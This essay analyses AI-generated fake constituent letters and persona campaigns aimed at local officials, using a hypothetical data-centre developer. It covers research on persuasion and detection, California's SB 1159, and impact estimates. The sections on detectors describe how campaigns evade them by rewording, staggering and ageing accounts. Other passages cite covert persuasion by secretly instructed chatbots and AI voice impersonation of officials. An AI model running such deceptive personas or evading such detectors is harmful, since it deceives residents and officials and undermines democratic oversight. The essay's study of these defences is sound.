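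Lucas notes in *Whose Opinions Do Politicians Know?* that politicians often say they pay more attention to particular constituents than to totals. Neblo's 2025 testimony to Congress, *The Future of Constituent Engagement*, reports that congressional staff say personalised messages influence their work, while low-effort digital messages can seem less authentic to them. Someone using a language model can add personal details with almost no effort, so an invented letter about a grandchild's asthma may get the attention that staff used to reserve for people who had worked on their letters.

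Officials also judge a letter differently depending on whether they agree with it. Butler and Dynes (2015), in *How Politicians Discount the Opinions of Constituents with Whom They Disagree*, showed state legislators and municipal officials a letter that supposedly came from a constituent. The letter supported the official's own position on an issue in half the cases and opposed it in the rest. Officials who read an opposing letter were less likely to think that the writer understood the issue or felt strongly about it, and more likely to suspect that it was a form letter from an interest group.

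Board members who already favour the data centre would therefore be the least suspicious of the developer's fake letters, but the developer doesn't need to change their votes. The letters could still be useful, because a nervous supporter on the board can point to them when neighbours complain. The same bias could also lead these members to dismiss genuine objections as an organised campaign.

Officials may also weigh a letter writer's supposed background, and someone inventing a resident can choose whichever job would impress the board. *Representing the Advantaged*, a book on political inequality, considers whether officials would judge the same letter about school vouchers differently if it came from a janitor instead of an attorney.

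Speakers who have lived in a place for a long time probably make a stronger impression. *Who Should Make Decisions?* (de Benedictis-Kessner, Einstein and Palmer, 2023) surveyed 13,619 people in 57 American cities and asked who should get priority to speak at a meeting about a housing development. In the group that saw no extra information, 76% chose a long-time homeowner, 39% someone who had bought a home two years earlier, 23% someone who had started renting there two years earlier, and 10% a resident of a nearby city who hoped to move in.

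Some officials share these residents' preferences. In 2022 a planning board member in Milton, Massachusetts, said they first wanted to know how long committee volunteers had lived in town. The "just moved here" persona is safer from awkward questions, but it would carry little weight with such a board. In the survey, 45% of people wanted to hear from the manager of the company that would construct the building, more than wanted to hear from a recent homebuyer, so the developer might get a better hearing under its own name than as an invented newcomer.

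Officials also listen to their own staff. The American Planning Association describes research by Li Fang and colleagues, who used text mining and a network model to study communication between planners and politicians. They found that effective, positive communication from planners can bring politicians' votes into line with planners' recommendations. But planners can also anticipate what politicians want and recommend that, so it is hard to tell who influenced whom. If planners do have this influence, persuading one of them could help the developer more than sending many letters to the board.

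### Thirty-two thousand emails to state legislators

The best-known test of AI-written letters to politicians took place in 2020. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, had undergraduates write left-wing and right-wing letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. They gave twelve of the letters as examples to GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, and had it write more. According to Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, the researchers' own account, a program then sent 32,398 emails, some written by the students and some by GPT-3, to more than 7,000 state legislators.

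Kreps and Kriner counted replies, reasoning that busy offices wouldn't answer obviously robotic messages. Legislators answered 15.4% of the emails written by GPT-3 and 17.3% of those written by students (Blackwood, 2023, *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails*). If half the emails came from each source and every reply was independent, the margin of error on the 1.9-point gap would be about 0.8 points, so the gap is probably real but small.

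The gap in reply rates between GPT-3's emails and human-written ones also varied by subject. Reply rates were almost identical on gun control and health care. GPT-3's emails got slightly more replies on education, though chance could explain the difference. They got fewer on policing, reproductive rights and taxes, but the gap was only about 4 percentage points.

Some legislators later told the researchers what had made them suspicious. One email came from "Rebecca Johnson", who claimed to be a single father. A letter on gun rights was inconsistent about which side it supported. Many messages lacked details about the district, and some legislators represented so few people that they could spot a fake from the name alone. According to Blackwood, the researchers think members of Congress would find such local clues harder to use. Most town councillors should find them easier to use, because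 they have fewer constituents than a state legislator.

The experiment compared emails written by GPT-3 with emails written by students, who were not writing to their own representatives about their own lives, so both sets were invented. It did not test whether politicians can tell AI from constituents, although it is often taken to show that they can't. A legislator who ignored every letter without a recognisable local name would have treated both sets alike, which would have helped to keep the gap between them small. The result shows that GPT-3 could replace a student writing fake letters. Measuring how much officials discount fake letters would require a third group of emails, from real residents.

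A reply also does not mean that a legislator will vote differently. It may be a standard paragraph that thanks the writer and promises to consider their views. Kreps and Kriner did not measure whether any legislator changed position, and a handful of emails spread over six subjects probably would not have caused that.

GPT-3 is now very old, and a current model would rarely describe Rebecca Johnson as a father. It could also search for the names of local roads and schools. The gap might therefore disappear today, but officials in 2026 have more reason to be suspicious than they did in 2020. No comparable experiment with current models and town councils seems to have appeared. *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication* (Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich, 2025) sets out instead to study whether knowing that AI may have drafted messages changes how people think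 about contacting officials.

### What suspicion does to real letters

Kreps and Kriner worry that officials will stop trusting their mail, because a letter no longer shows that someone cared enough to write it. In *Arguing with the Machine*, McCabe makes a similar complaint about the long, polished rebuttals that anyone with a cheap AI subscription can now send a legislator.

A small calculation shows how quickly the value of letters can fall. Suppose a board member thinks there is a 30% chance that most residents support the data centre. She expects that fifteen supportive letters would arrive 40% of the time if most residents did support it, and 10% of the time if they didn't. If she is sure that the letters are genuine, she should raise her estimate to 63%:

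(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.63

Now suppose she also sees a 20% chance that someone is running a fake campaign, which would produce fifteen letters whatever residents thought. The chance of seeing the letters becomes 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52 if most residents support the plan, and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28 if they don't. Her estimate should then rise only to 44%:

(0.3 × 0.52) / (0.3 × 0.52 + 0.7 × 0.28) = 0.44

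The fifteen letters have lost more than half their effect, even if real neighbours wrote them all. If officials reason like this, fake letters become less useful to the developer as they become more common, but so do real letters from residents who oppose the developer. This may matter less to a company that can send a lobbyist to meet the board.

### When a chatbot answers the letter

Some officials now use AI to handle their mail. OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025) reports that staff in Washington state used ChatGPT to summarise large batches of public comment and give feedback on policy. When an older resident of Bellingham emailed that he couldn't afford his utilities, a city official pasted the message into ChatGPT and asked for "a sympathetic response". The draft thanked him for sharing his concerns "so clearly and thoughtfully".

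If Kreps and Kriner repeated their experiment with such offices, a model could have written some of the replies they counted. A warm reply would give the developer even less evidence of what the official thought.

Summaries may matter more than replies. If a planner uses a model to condense 200 comments, the board might read that many residents welcome the tax revenue. The summary may omit the odd phrase or wrong street name that would have made a careful reader suspicious. Congressional staff also use AI to sort constituent mail, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and Keeping Pace, a newsletter about technology in Congress, reports that lobbyists and advocacy groups already use AI agents to streamline their dealings with lawmakers. Another model could therefore process an agent's message first, and a person might see only the output.

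### Letters that lobbyists write for officials

Companies were writing letters for local officials to send long before they had AI. D'Angelo (2022), in *Gas Giants Ghostwrote Letters Of Support From Elected Officials*, reported on internal emails from two pipeline firms, Williams and TC Energy. The firms' lobbyists and consultants had written letters praising gas projects, which local officials in Virginia and North Carolina sent to federal regulators. Williams was also behind the pipeline in Forsyth County, where mass emails later annoyed the commissioners.

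Floodlight's *The gas lobby is weakening Southern California's boldest clean-air plan in decades* (2025) reports that Southern California Gas employees sent "urgent" requests to mayors and other officials in December 2024, months before the mass emails about gas heaters reached the South Coast air district. The employees asked officials to write letters, testify and pass resolutions against the district's rules. Their emails misleadingly claimed that the rules would ban the sale of all gas furnaces and water heaters.

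Many officials cooperated. A member of Ontario's city council received the gas company's talking points and testified against the rules. The city of Norco received a sample letter and sent back the letter of opposition the company had requested. An official in Lake Elsinore forwarded a copy of the city's letter to a company employee, who replied with enthusiastic thanks.

A consultant for BizFed, a business group that also opposed the rules, supplied a draft letter, and several governments copied it onto their own letterhead. The air district received almost identical letters from Lake Forest, Loma Linda and the Orange County Council of Governments. The consultant also supplied a draft resolution, which Loma Linda's council passed on 14 January 2025. A spokesperson for the air district said its staff had not known that the company and its allies were asking officials to do these things.

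The air district postponed its vote by six months and softened the rules, cutting the expected reduction in pollution from 10 tons a day to 6. It cited concerns about cost, available technology and consumer choice. Some of those concerns were genuine, so the changes can't be attributed to the letters alone. But the company's side had obtained official letters from several governments by sending a few emails and some drafts, without inventing any residents.

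The local officials knew who had written the drafts and chose to sign them. Many probably agreed with the content, or trusted a utility they had dealt with for years. Any deception was in the claim about a ban and in what the air district didn't know. The matching wording suggested that several letters shared an author, but it didn't show who had asked for them.

### Chinese influence on local politicians

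Foreign governments have also tried to influence local politicians through personal relationships. In July 2022 the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, a US government agency, warned state and local leaders that China's government might use them to push for federal policies it wanted. The agency said that Chinese operatives may approach politicians early in their careers, hoping they will rise to higher office.

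In December 2024 federal prosecutors in California charged Yaoning Sun with acting as an illegal agent of China. Sun had managed the campaign of a candidate who won a seat on a southern California city council in 2022, and prosecutors alleged that an associate had told him to report on the politician to Chinese officials. Sun pleaded guilty in 2025. The charge didn't require proof that any council vote had changed, so the case is evidence of an attempt to gain access, not of foreign control of the city.

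Sun gained access by working on a campaign, which involves months of meetings, favours and shared worry about the result. AI agents could have drafted his reports, but they could not easily have formed such a close relationship with a candidate.

### Impersonating officials

A controller could impersonate someone the official already obeys or trusts instead of inventing residents. In May 2025 the FBI warned that impersonators posing as senior American officials had been sending texts and AI-generated voice messages since April, according to the American Hospital Association (2025). Many of the recipients were current or former senior federal and state officials. The FBI didn't disclose how many people the impersonators had targeted, according to The Express Tribune's *Hackers using AI voice and texts to impersonate US officials, FBI warns*.

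The FBI issued another warning in December, citing evidence that people had posed as senior state officials, cabinet members and members of Congress since 2023, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *FBI Warns of Increase in AI-Generated Impersonations of Senior U.S. Officials* (2025). Their targets included officials' relatives and acquaintances. The impersonators discussed policy and proposed meetings, but also asked for personal documents and money.

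Biometric Update's *AI impersonation attacks against US officials growing more sophisticated, FBI warns* describes an operation in the summer of 2025 that used AI voice and text tools to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio and contact foreign ministers and senior American officials. Someone also posed as Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, in messages and calls to senators, governors and business leaders. Some recipients heard a voice like hers, and the impersonator asked for a list of people who might receive presidential pardons, among other things, according to Biometric Update's *FBI warns of AI-generated voice scams impersonating government officials*.

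Tailored deception can work on a large share of people, at least for small requests. In a 2024 experiment, Fred Heiding and colleagues split 101 volunteers into groups and sent each group a different kind of deceptive email. About 54% clicked the link in emails that AI had researched and written by itself, the same share as for emails by human experts. Only 12% clicked the link in generic emails. Each group had only about 25 people, so the 54% figures could easily be 20 points too high or too low. The advantage over generic emails is too large to be chance, but the groups were too small to show that AI and experts are equally good.

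A click is quick and private, but a board member votes in public, usually after weeks of discussion with colleagues and staff. If a fake message from the county chair urged her to approve the data centre, she would probably mention it the next time they met. Members of a town board may see each other every fortnight, whereas governors and foreign ministers can go months without seeing the secretary of state.

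Impersonation therefore seems better suited to stealing information than to winning votes. With access to a member's email, the developer could learn who was undecided and what worried them. But gaining that access would be a serious crime, and an investigation could stop a project that might have won approval honestly.

### What agents could add

Agents could make lobbying like the gas company's faster and harder to notice. Suppose a company wants support from 40 local governments with five members each. A lobbyist who spent an hour on each member, reading old minutes and drafting a letter, would need 200 hours, or five 40-hour weeks. Agents could do it in an afternoon and give each letter different wording and local figures. If the gas company's letters had varied this way, the air district would have had no matching letters to compare, though public records requests could still have uncovered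 the emails that went with them.

Agents could also record what each official has said about traffic, water or the school budget, and suggest when to call. Experienced lobbyists already do this for the members who matter most. With agents, the company could do it for every member of every small board, including boards that were never worth a lobbyist's time.

The official still has to want to help. Norco's officials were responding to an employee of a large utility that serves the region. They would probably have politely refused an unknown resident who asked for a letter on city letterhead. Companies can also offer things that a persona can't, such as jobs, tax revenue and campaign donations, or threaten a lawsuit that a town can't afford. Agents can draft the offer or the threat, but it is credible only if someone has the money to back it.

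Personal contact is harder for agents to replace. The politicians whom Walgrave and Soontjens surveyed ranked it first, and agents can't meet a board member at the farmland and point out where the trees will go. The developer's employees can, so the developer would probably gain more by using agents to prepare them for meetings than by inventing two hundred residents. If the board discovered that the residents were invented, it would doubt the employees too.

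## Detecting coordinated campaigns and verifying residents

If the planning board suspects that one controller wrote the fifteen letters it received, it can use software to look for signs of coordination or contact the senders. Software works best against large, repetitive campaigns, while contacting senders works best when someone has used real people's names. Both methods would have difficulty detecting the developer's invented residents.

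### What software can look for

*Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) explains that detection software can examine a single account, a single message or a group of accounts. An account might look suspicious because it is a week old and has no followers, and a message might look suspicious because it is as uniformly polished as a language model's text. A group might look suspicious because its accounts keep posting the same link within minutes of one another, which strangers would be unlikely to do by chance.

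Writing style has become a poor way to detect coordinated campaigns, because so many honest people use language models. In July 2026 the Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship in over a third of web pages published since ChatGPT's release. Many documents also mix human and AI writing. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* describes a filing by the satellite company Embratel. An AI-text detector divided the filing into 17 overlapping pieces, and the first seven, including much of the legal argument, scored below 4% for AI. The detector gave the whole filing a score of 35% and labeled it "AI Detected", although a real company had sent it.

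Software that compares accounts avoids this problem because it checks whether they act independently, regardless of who wrote the words. The simplest version searches for duplicates. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of comments to federal agencies, removed mass campaigns by looking for identical or nearly identical submissions. This method catches form letters but would miss a campaign in which every letter is different.

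### Ten fake channels on Telegram

In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested how well detectors work when a campaign stops repeating itself. They collected posts from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the wars in Gaza and Iran, then added fake channels written by a language model to their copy of the data. Most campaigns had ten channels. Each channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, and usually four that pushed an invented story. The researchers knew which channels were fake, so they could score each detector exactly.

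Each score below is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen campaign channel as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| What the detector compares | Score when it suits the campaign | Score when the campaign adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text within an hour | Perfect | 0.36–0.53 if each channel rewords the message |
| Posting in the same two-minute periods | 0.95–0.97 | 0.42–0.54 if posts are spread over six hours |
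| The same link within an hour | Perfect | No use if the campaign drops the link |
| Similar wording within six hours | 0.86–0.93 for reworded posts that share unusual names | 0.74–0.80 if the story has no unusual names |
| Similar meaning within six hours | 1.00 at four campaign posts a day | 0.87–0.94 at one a day, with no unusual names |

Rewording, staggering and dropping links cost a controller almost nothing. Meaning is harder to disguise. The last detector turns each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that a post and its Russian translation get similar numbers. It then counts the pairs of posts that match and adjusts for how much each channel publishes:

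tie between two channels = *c* / √(*n*₁ × *n*₂)

Here *c* is the number of matching pairs, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the two channels' post counts. Two news channels with 400 posts each and 20 matching pairs have a tie of 0.05, while two small channels with 100 posts each and 20 matching pairs have a tie of 0.20. Without this adjustment, big news channels looked more suspicious than the fake channels because they were all covering the same war.

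This detector found every campaign that posted its story four times a day, even when half the channels wrote in Russian. It scored a high 0.87 to 0.94 against the quiet campaigns, but because real channels far outnumbered fake ones, an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one fake. To catch eight in ten of the channels in the hardest campaign, the detector also had to flag about one in six real channels.

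Those errors fell on some groups much more than others. The detector flagged 27% of channels aligned with Iran, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels, and none of the eight Israeli ones. Channels that relay the same sources look coordinated even when different people run them independently. Similarly, if members of a residents' association all wrote to the council after the same meeting, their honest letters could look coordinated, perhaps more so than the developer's fake ones.

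The developer's personas could be quieter than any of these campaigns and mention the data centre only once a week. They would then have fewer chances to persuade anyone, so a detector can limit a campaign even if it fails to find it.

### High scores on old accounts

Some detectors have far better reported results. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combined profile details, activity patterns and signs of AI writing, and correctly classified 98.5% of accounts in one public collection of AI-run bots and 97.5% in another. In the first collection, the bots date from 2023, but the human accounts came from older collections such as Midterm-2018. The detector uses each account's creation date, so it may partly have learned to tell old accounts from new ones. The second collection came from a simulated network.

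Detection software would cause problems in a town even if it were 98% accurate. In the online group with 2,000 members and 14 personas, software that correctly classified 98% of the personas and 98% of the real residents would flag nearly all the personas, but it would also wrongly flag about 40 residents.

An account's history is harder to fake than its writing. *Account-history features for social bot detection* (Katyal, 2026) compared two detectors on 2,432 hand-labelled Twitter accounts. The one that used only facts such as the account's age, followers and form of username scored 0.977 on the same scale as the Telegram detectors, while the one that used only text scored 0.830. When Katyal edited the bots' posts to look more human, the text detector got worse and the history detector hardly changed.

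But 46% of the human accounts in that sample had a verified badge, which Twitter then gave mainly to prominent people. Bots are easier to distinguish from those accounts than from the new account of an ordinary resident. Katyal also notes that bots can defeat any test based on account age if their operators wait long enough. A developer may know years in advance that it will need a permit, which would give it time to age the accounts. If it bought old accounts instead, a sudden change in their behavior might expose them. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) explores this approach.

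A harder test used bots that learned to avoid detection. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) analysed a five-day experiment on a small social network with 80 bots and 225 recruits, 86 of whom took an active part. The bots earned rewards for spreading their views and lost points when the network's own detector suspended them. Ready-made detectors classified between 39% and 56% of accounts correctly, including one that scored 51% by labelling every account a bot.

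The participants' combined reports were right 65% of the time, but that figure depends on giving extra weight to people who had proved good at spotting bots, and a town wouldn't know who they were. Participants also never reported 38 of the 80 bots. Retraining the detectors on accounts from the experiment and then adding the human reports raised accuracy to about 80%, the best result, but the retrained detectors reached 78% without human help. Retraining required a set of accounts already known to be bots, which a town facing its first campaign would not have.

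### Defences that Schroeder and colleagues propose

Schroeder and colleagues expect an arms race, so they aim to make swarms more expensive and more likely to be discovered rather than to stop them all. They want platforms to monitor live traffic for statistically unlikely coordination and to undergo outside audits. They doubt that platforms would do this well voluntarily, because fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. But they acknowledge that a government could use a legal monitoring requirement to punish platforms it dislikes, and that swarms could learn to imitate the statistical patterns of a real grassroots campaign.

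Users could also choose an "AI shield" that labels or hides posts from probable swarm accounts. Schroeder and colleagues warn that a swarm could use false reports to get its opponents' posts labelled or hidden. In a group with 40 regular posters, 14 personas reporting the same angry neighbour might well get her labelled as a probable swarm account.

Another proposal is to test detectors on simulated swarms in simulated networks, but the Telegram study is evidence against relying on this. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulated Telegram, where the detector that had found every loud campaign in the real data scored only about 0.6. The simulated channels wrote such similar posts that the whole network looked like one campaign. The detector gave a typical simulated channel a suspicion score about 40 times that of a typical real one. Adding simulated campaigns to real data worked much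 better as a test. Real feeds may also become more uniform as more people write with AI, which could make detectors less reliable there too.

Schroeder and colleagues also suggest using openly labelled defensive agents, under independent oversight, to answer a swarm with accurate information. They call this perhaps the most perilous of their ideas. A county government could use such agents to correct a false claim about water bills, but a government that wanted the data centre could also use them to drown out the project's critics.

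Schroeder and colleagues have more confidence in stronger proof of identity, though they worry about biometrics and about whistleblowers who need anonymity. *Personhood credentials* (2024) proposes a digital credential that would address some of these worries. It would let people prove they are human without giving their name, and a government or another trusted institution could issue it without requiring fingerprints or eye scans. It wouldn't help people who lack the documents to get a credential, or stop someone from hijacking or renting one. It also wouldn't show that its holder lives in the town, unless a local institution issued it only to residents.

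The remaining proposals aim to gather evidence of swarms or make them less profitable. An "AI Influence Observatory" would link universities and nonprofits that publish verified reports of swarms. Marcus adds in *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy* that governments must not run it and that researchers need a legal right to platforms' data. A zoning dispute could easily be over before the network noticed it. Cutting off swarms' advertising revenue would do little to deter a developer who wants a permit, but action against companies that sell fake accounts might raise the developer's costs.

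Any of these defences may work less well in some languages than in others. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which is about Africa, argues that a shortage of training data can weaken detection and fact-checking but also make it harder to run a fully automated campaign. A town where many residents speak a less common language could see both effects.

### What replies from senders can show

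An agency can check the letters it receives by contacting the people named on them, which takes no special software. In the South Coast case, three of the five people who answered the air district did not know about the message sent in their name. If those five were typical of all the senders, about 60% of the messages would have been false.

Three denials in five answers give an estimate of 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 15% to 95%. If the true share were 15%, three or more denials in five would occur by chance about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 95%, three or fewer would be about as rare. The interval excludes shares beyond these limits because they would make the result even less likely.

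To estimate the share within five percentage points, the agency would need about 385 replies:

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 385

The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, and 0.5 is the share that requires the largest sample. Only 5 of the 172 people contacted (2.9%) had replied. At that rate, getting 385 replies would mean contacting about 13,000 people, well over half of everyone who supposedly wrote.

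Even then, the answer could be badly wrong, because people who reply may differ from people who don't. Someone who discovers a forged letter in her name has a reason to write back angrily, while a genuine sender may see no need to reply. Even with only 10% of the messages false, three denials in five replies would be expected if people who hadn't written were about 13 times as likely to reply as those who had. The bias could also run the other way, since an invented person with a dead email address never replies. With 90% of the messages false, the same result would be expected if genuine senders were six times as likely to reply. A few people may also have forgotten sending a message.

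Of the 172 people contacted, three denied writing the messages sent under their names, two confirmed writing them, and it is unknown whether the other 167 wrote theirs. The share of false messages among the 172 could therefore be anywhere from 2% to 99%. Emailing 13,000 people would not narrow that range if the reply rate stayed the same.

The agency would learn more by choosing 100 senders at random and trying to reach them by phone, by post and in person. Suppose that 80 eventually answered and 48 denied writing. The share of all 100 who would deny writing would then be between 48% and 68%, and sampling error would add about ten points on either side. That estimate is imprecise, but the agency could still tell whether the problem was small.

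An agency that only wants to know whether anyone forged letters needs fewer answers. If 10% of messages are false and the people who answer are typical, 30 answers have a 96% chance of including at least one person who denies sending the message. This is roughly how the Forsyth County commissioners detected the campaign there.

The developer's personas would pass such a check, so the board would have to find out whether the retired teacher exists, for example by mailing a code to her address and asking her to send it back.

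### California's new law

Christopher Cabaldon argued in the California Senate that AI-generated requests and comments were already overwhelming small local governments, according to KALW's *New bill would allow local governments to disregard AI-generated submissions* (2026). His bill, SB 1159, passed its final votes 74–0 and 37–0, and the governor signed it on 30 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) reproduces the official text, Chapter 863 of the Statutes of 2026. The law has no urgency clause and sets no starting date, so under California's usual rule it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

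The law excludes AI systems from the definition of "members of the public" in the Brown Act and of "persons" in the Public Records Act and several other laws on open government and planning. A council therefore won't have to take comments from an autonomous agent or answer its records requests.

A separate section, 8319, forbids anyone from knowingly using AI to falsely represent that a real person contacted or appeared before a government agency. It would cover the developer's letters from the retired teacher, but not her posts in the town's online group, because those don't go to an agency. It also doesn't seem to cover letters sent under stolen names without AI, which may be what happened in the Bay Area, although other laws against impersonation might. The section contains no penalty, so it is unclear what would happen to a developer who broke it.

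California already had a law against deceptive bots, but it applies only to bots that mislead people to sell something or to influence "a vote in an election", which doesn't include a planning board's vote on a permit.

Residents may still use AI to participate themselves, including as an aid for a disability, if the volume is "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". This clearly allows a single letter written with a chatbot's help, but probably not a service that objects to every project under review on one citizen's behalf.

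### The critics' objections

Oakland Privacy, a group that campaigns against surveillance, and the First Amendment Coalition, which defends press freedom and open government, opposed the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis for a June hearing, quotes both. They mainly worried that officials would decide who counts as human without clear criteria. Oakland Privacy pointed out that thousands of similar emails can be legitimate, and that the Brown Act lets people comment without giving their real name or address. To judge accurately, officials might have to invade commenters' privacy. The First Amendment Coalition feared that a city could call an inconvenient requester an AI and ignore the request.

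The committee partly addressed this with amendments that protect residents' own use of AI and ban faking a person's participation, a rule aimed at fraud rather than at software. But the law still has no procedure for a resident to prove that she is human after a clerk decides otherwise.

Agencies may use a "disclosure verification tool" to check for AI. California requires large AI companies to provide such tools for audio, images and video that their own systems made, so one might expose a fake face in a video meeting. The requirement does not cover text, so the tools are little help with letters.

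The First Amendment Coalition also argued that the bill could deter journalists and researchers who use AI to send the same records request to many agencies, and that agencies can already ask people to narrow excessive requests. The amendment only partly addresses the concern about deterrence, since sending a request to every city in California is useful because it goes beyond an ordinary volume.

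Supporters, including the state's associations of cities and counties, replied that AI tools make it easier than ever to misrepresent public opinion. They wrote to lawmakers that "many" people in the air district's check were unaware of the messages, but the actual number was three. The committee noted that no agency currently treats AI as a person, so it wasn't entirely clear what the new definitions would change. The ban on fake participation therefore looks like the more important part of the law.

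### A similar bill in Congress

Congress is considering a related bill for federal agencies, the Comment Integrity and Management Act. An amendment published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would make agencies verify "to the greatest extent possible" that a human submitted each electronic comment. The Office of Congressman Clay Higgins, the bill's sponsor, says the House passed an earlier version in May 2024. A committee approved the new version by 24 votes to 19 on 22 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026), but it is not yet law.

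The bill wouldn't apply to a town council. Its test would also miss a person who pastes in letters a model wrote in the names of invented neighbours. *Personhood credentials* notes that the usual check for a human, a puzzle on a web page, no longer works well against advanced AI.

Agencies could instead use AI to remove suspicious comments, but Perez, Jensen and colleagues warn in *Public Segmentation and the Impact of AI Use in E-Rulemaking* that this may damage the legitimacy of the resulting rules. A strict filter could also silence people who need help writing comments. Arsenault and Kreps (2026) note in *Whose voice counts?* that language models might help ordinary citizens understand dense policy documents and write effective comments, although well-funded groups could benefit more.

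### Other ways to hear from residents

A board reads letters partly to find out about problems it has missed and partly to judge what the town wants. Fake letters do much less harm to the first purpose. If an invented teacher writes that lorries will pass the primary school, staff can still check the route. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that agencies use AI to group comments by the issues they raise. Agencies could count form letters as a sign of how much people care, but not as separate evidence.

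This is also why some scholars have been less alarmed. In *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments*, Balla and colleagues (2022) concluded that such comments were not a crisis for federal rule-making and knew of no evidence of widespread harm. But they wrote before ChatGPT, and about federal agencies, which have less reason than an elected board to count letters.

To judge what the town wants, the board has better options than counting letters.

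| Method | What it stops | What it costs | Whom it may exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure portal that emails each sender a confirmation link | Letters in the name of someone whose email account the sender doesn't control | Software and some staff time | People without email or internet access |
| Identity or address check | Most invented residents, and outsiders posing as residents | Staff to handle failed checks, and safe storage of personal data | People without documents or a fixed address, and those who fear retaliation |
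| Random-sample survey | Anyone who tries to add voices by sending more messages | Design, postage, reminders and several weeks | People missing from the address list, and those who don't reply |
| Citizens' panel chosen by lottery | The same, and snap judgements by people who know little about the plan | Staff, expert speakers, and payment for days of residents' time | People who can't get time off work or childcare |

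A confirmation link is cheap, and it might have prevented the disputed emails in the Bay Area and Forsyth County if whoever sent them had only typed in other people's details. It wouldn't stop the developer, whose personas have their own email accounts. An address check would, but a Californian council can't require one if people may comment anonymously. The council could instead make the check optional and label letters from confirmed residents, while still reading the rest.

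The board chooses whom to survey, so two hundred personas can't add themselves to the sample. If a fifth of households answered, the board could get 385 replies by sending 1,925 letters, far fewer than the 13,000 contacts needed to check the air district's emails. Non-response is still a problem, but a smaller one, because the town can compare those who answered with census figures on age and home ownership and adjust for the differences.

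A citizens' panel can study the water supply and question the developer, which survey respondents can't do. But it is too small to serve as a poll, since with 30 members the margin of error is about 18 points. The members would also be an obvious target for lobbying, so the town might keep their names private until they finish.

Replacing open comment entirely would probably be unpopular. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (Yan, Krupnikov and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 72 people in Ann Arbor and Seattle. Of these, 72% thought public comment leads to better outcomes for residents, but only 28% felt that local government heard their own voice. That share rose to 46% after they used a tool to search and read real comments from council meetings. The sample was small, and some people may simply have given more favorable answers the second time.

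A searchable record of written comments would have another benefit, because residents could look for letters in their own names.

All of these methods measure what residents think at the time. If the personas had spent a year persuading residents before the survey went out, the results would include the opinions they had changed. The board would have no good reason to exclude the residents who had been persuaded, since those residents would sincerely hold the views they reported.

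## A worked estimate for a town of 50,000 adults

If the developer's town has 50,000 adults, and a survey asks them to rate their support for the data centre from 1 to 5, multiplying four quantities gives a rough estimate of how far the personas could move the average answer:

average shift = share reached × share of those who engage × effect on each × share of the effect that lasts

Experiments supply the last two quantities. Nobody has measured the first two for a campaign of local personas, so they have to be guesses.

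### Long conversations and passing remarks

Suppose the personas reach 30% of adults, or 15,000 people, and a tenth of those (1,500 people) hold a full conversation about the data centre. Each conversation has the effect that Velez and colleagues measured for a single open attempt at persuasion, 0.49 points. The scale runs from 1 to 5, a range of four points, so 0.49 is about 12% of the range. Before any of the effect fades, the town's average moves by:

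0.30 × 0.10 × 0.49 = 0.0147 points, or about 0.4% of the range

It is reasonable to use the figure for an open attempt even though the personas hide that they are AI. Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot was equally persuasive whether it claimed to be human or admitted to being an AI.

Alternatively, the personas could avoid long conversations and make passing remarks that all 15,000 people see. Eight weeks of hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.05 points, which gives:

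0.30 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.015 points, or about 0.4% of the range

The share who engage is 1 here because the 0.05 effect is already averaged over everyone who had the secretly instructed assistant, including the 40% who never saw an argument. The two campaigns have the same estimated total effect because the remarks have a tenth of the effect per person but affect ten times as many people.

If the personas reached every adult, either campaign would move the average by about 1.2% of the range. To move it by 12%, they would need a full conversation with everyone in town.

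The estimate for passing remarks is much less certain than the one for long conversations. The confidence interval for the hidden effect runs from zero to about twice the estimate, so the town's shift could be anywhere from zero to 0.7% of the range. For long conversations, the same kind of error puts the shift between 0.3% and 0.4%.

The tie between long conversations and passing remarks also may not hold for opponents, the people the developer most needs to persuade. Velez and colleagues' averages mix people pushed towards basic income with people pushed away from it. Open conversations moved opponents of the policy by 0.22 standard deviations and supporters by 0.42. Hidden arguments moved opponents more than supporters, by 0.057 against 0.022. With the opponents' figures, long conversations would shift the town by about 0.2% of the range and passing remarks by about 0.6%. The researchers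 hadn't planned the comparison for hidden arguments, so it's weak evidence that remarks work better on opponents.

All of these shifts shrink with time. If 40% of a conversation's effect remains after a month, as in the British experiments, a shift of 0.4% of the range shrinks to 0.15%. The figure for remarks already accounts for some of this decline.

The developer could keep repeating the message, but it's unclear how much that adds. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) found that the effect of one short article or video clip can last up to a week. They also concluded that testing whether repeated doses add up would need an unrealistic number of participants. Velez and colleagues ran seven weekly surveys about basic income during the treatment and found no detectable effect in any of them, and no clear growth over time. The formula therefore counts each resident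 once.

### From average opinion to votes

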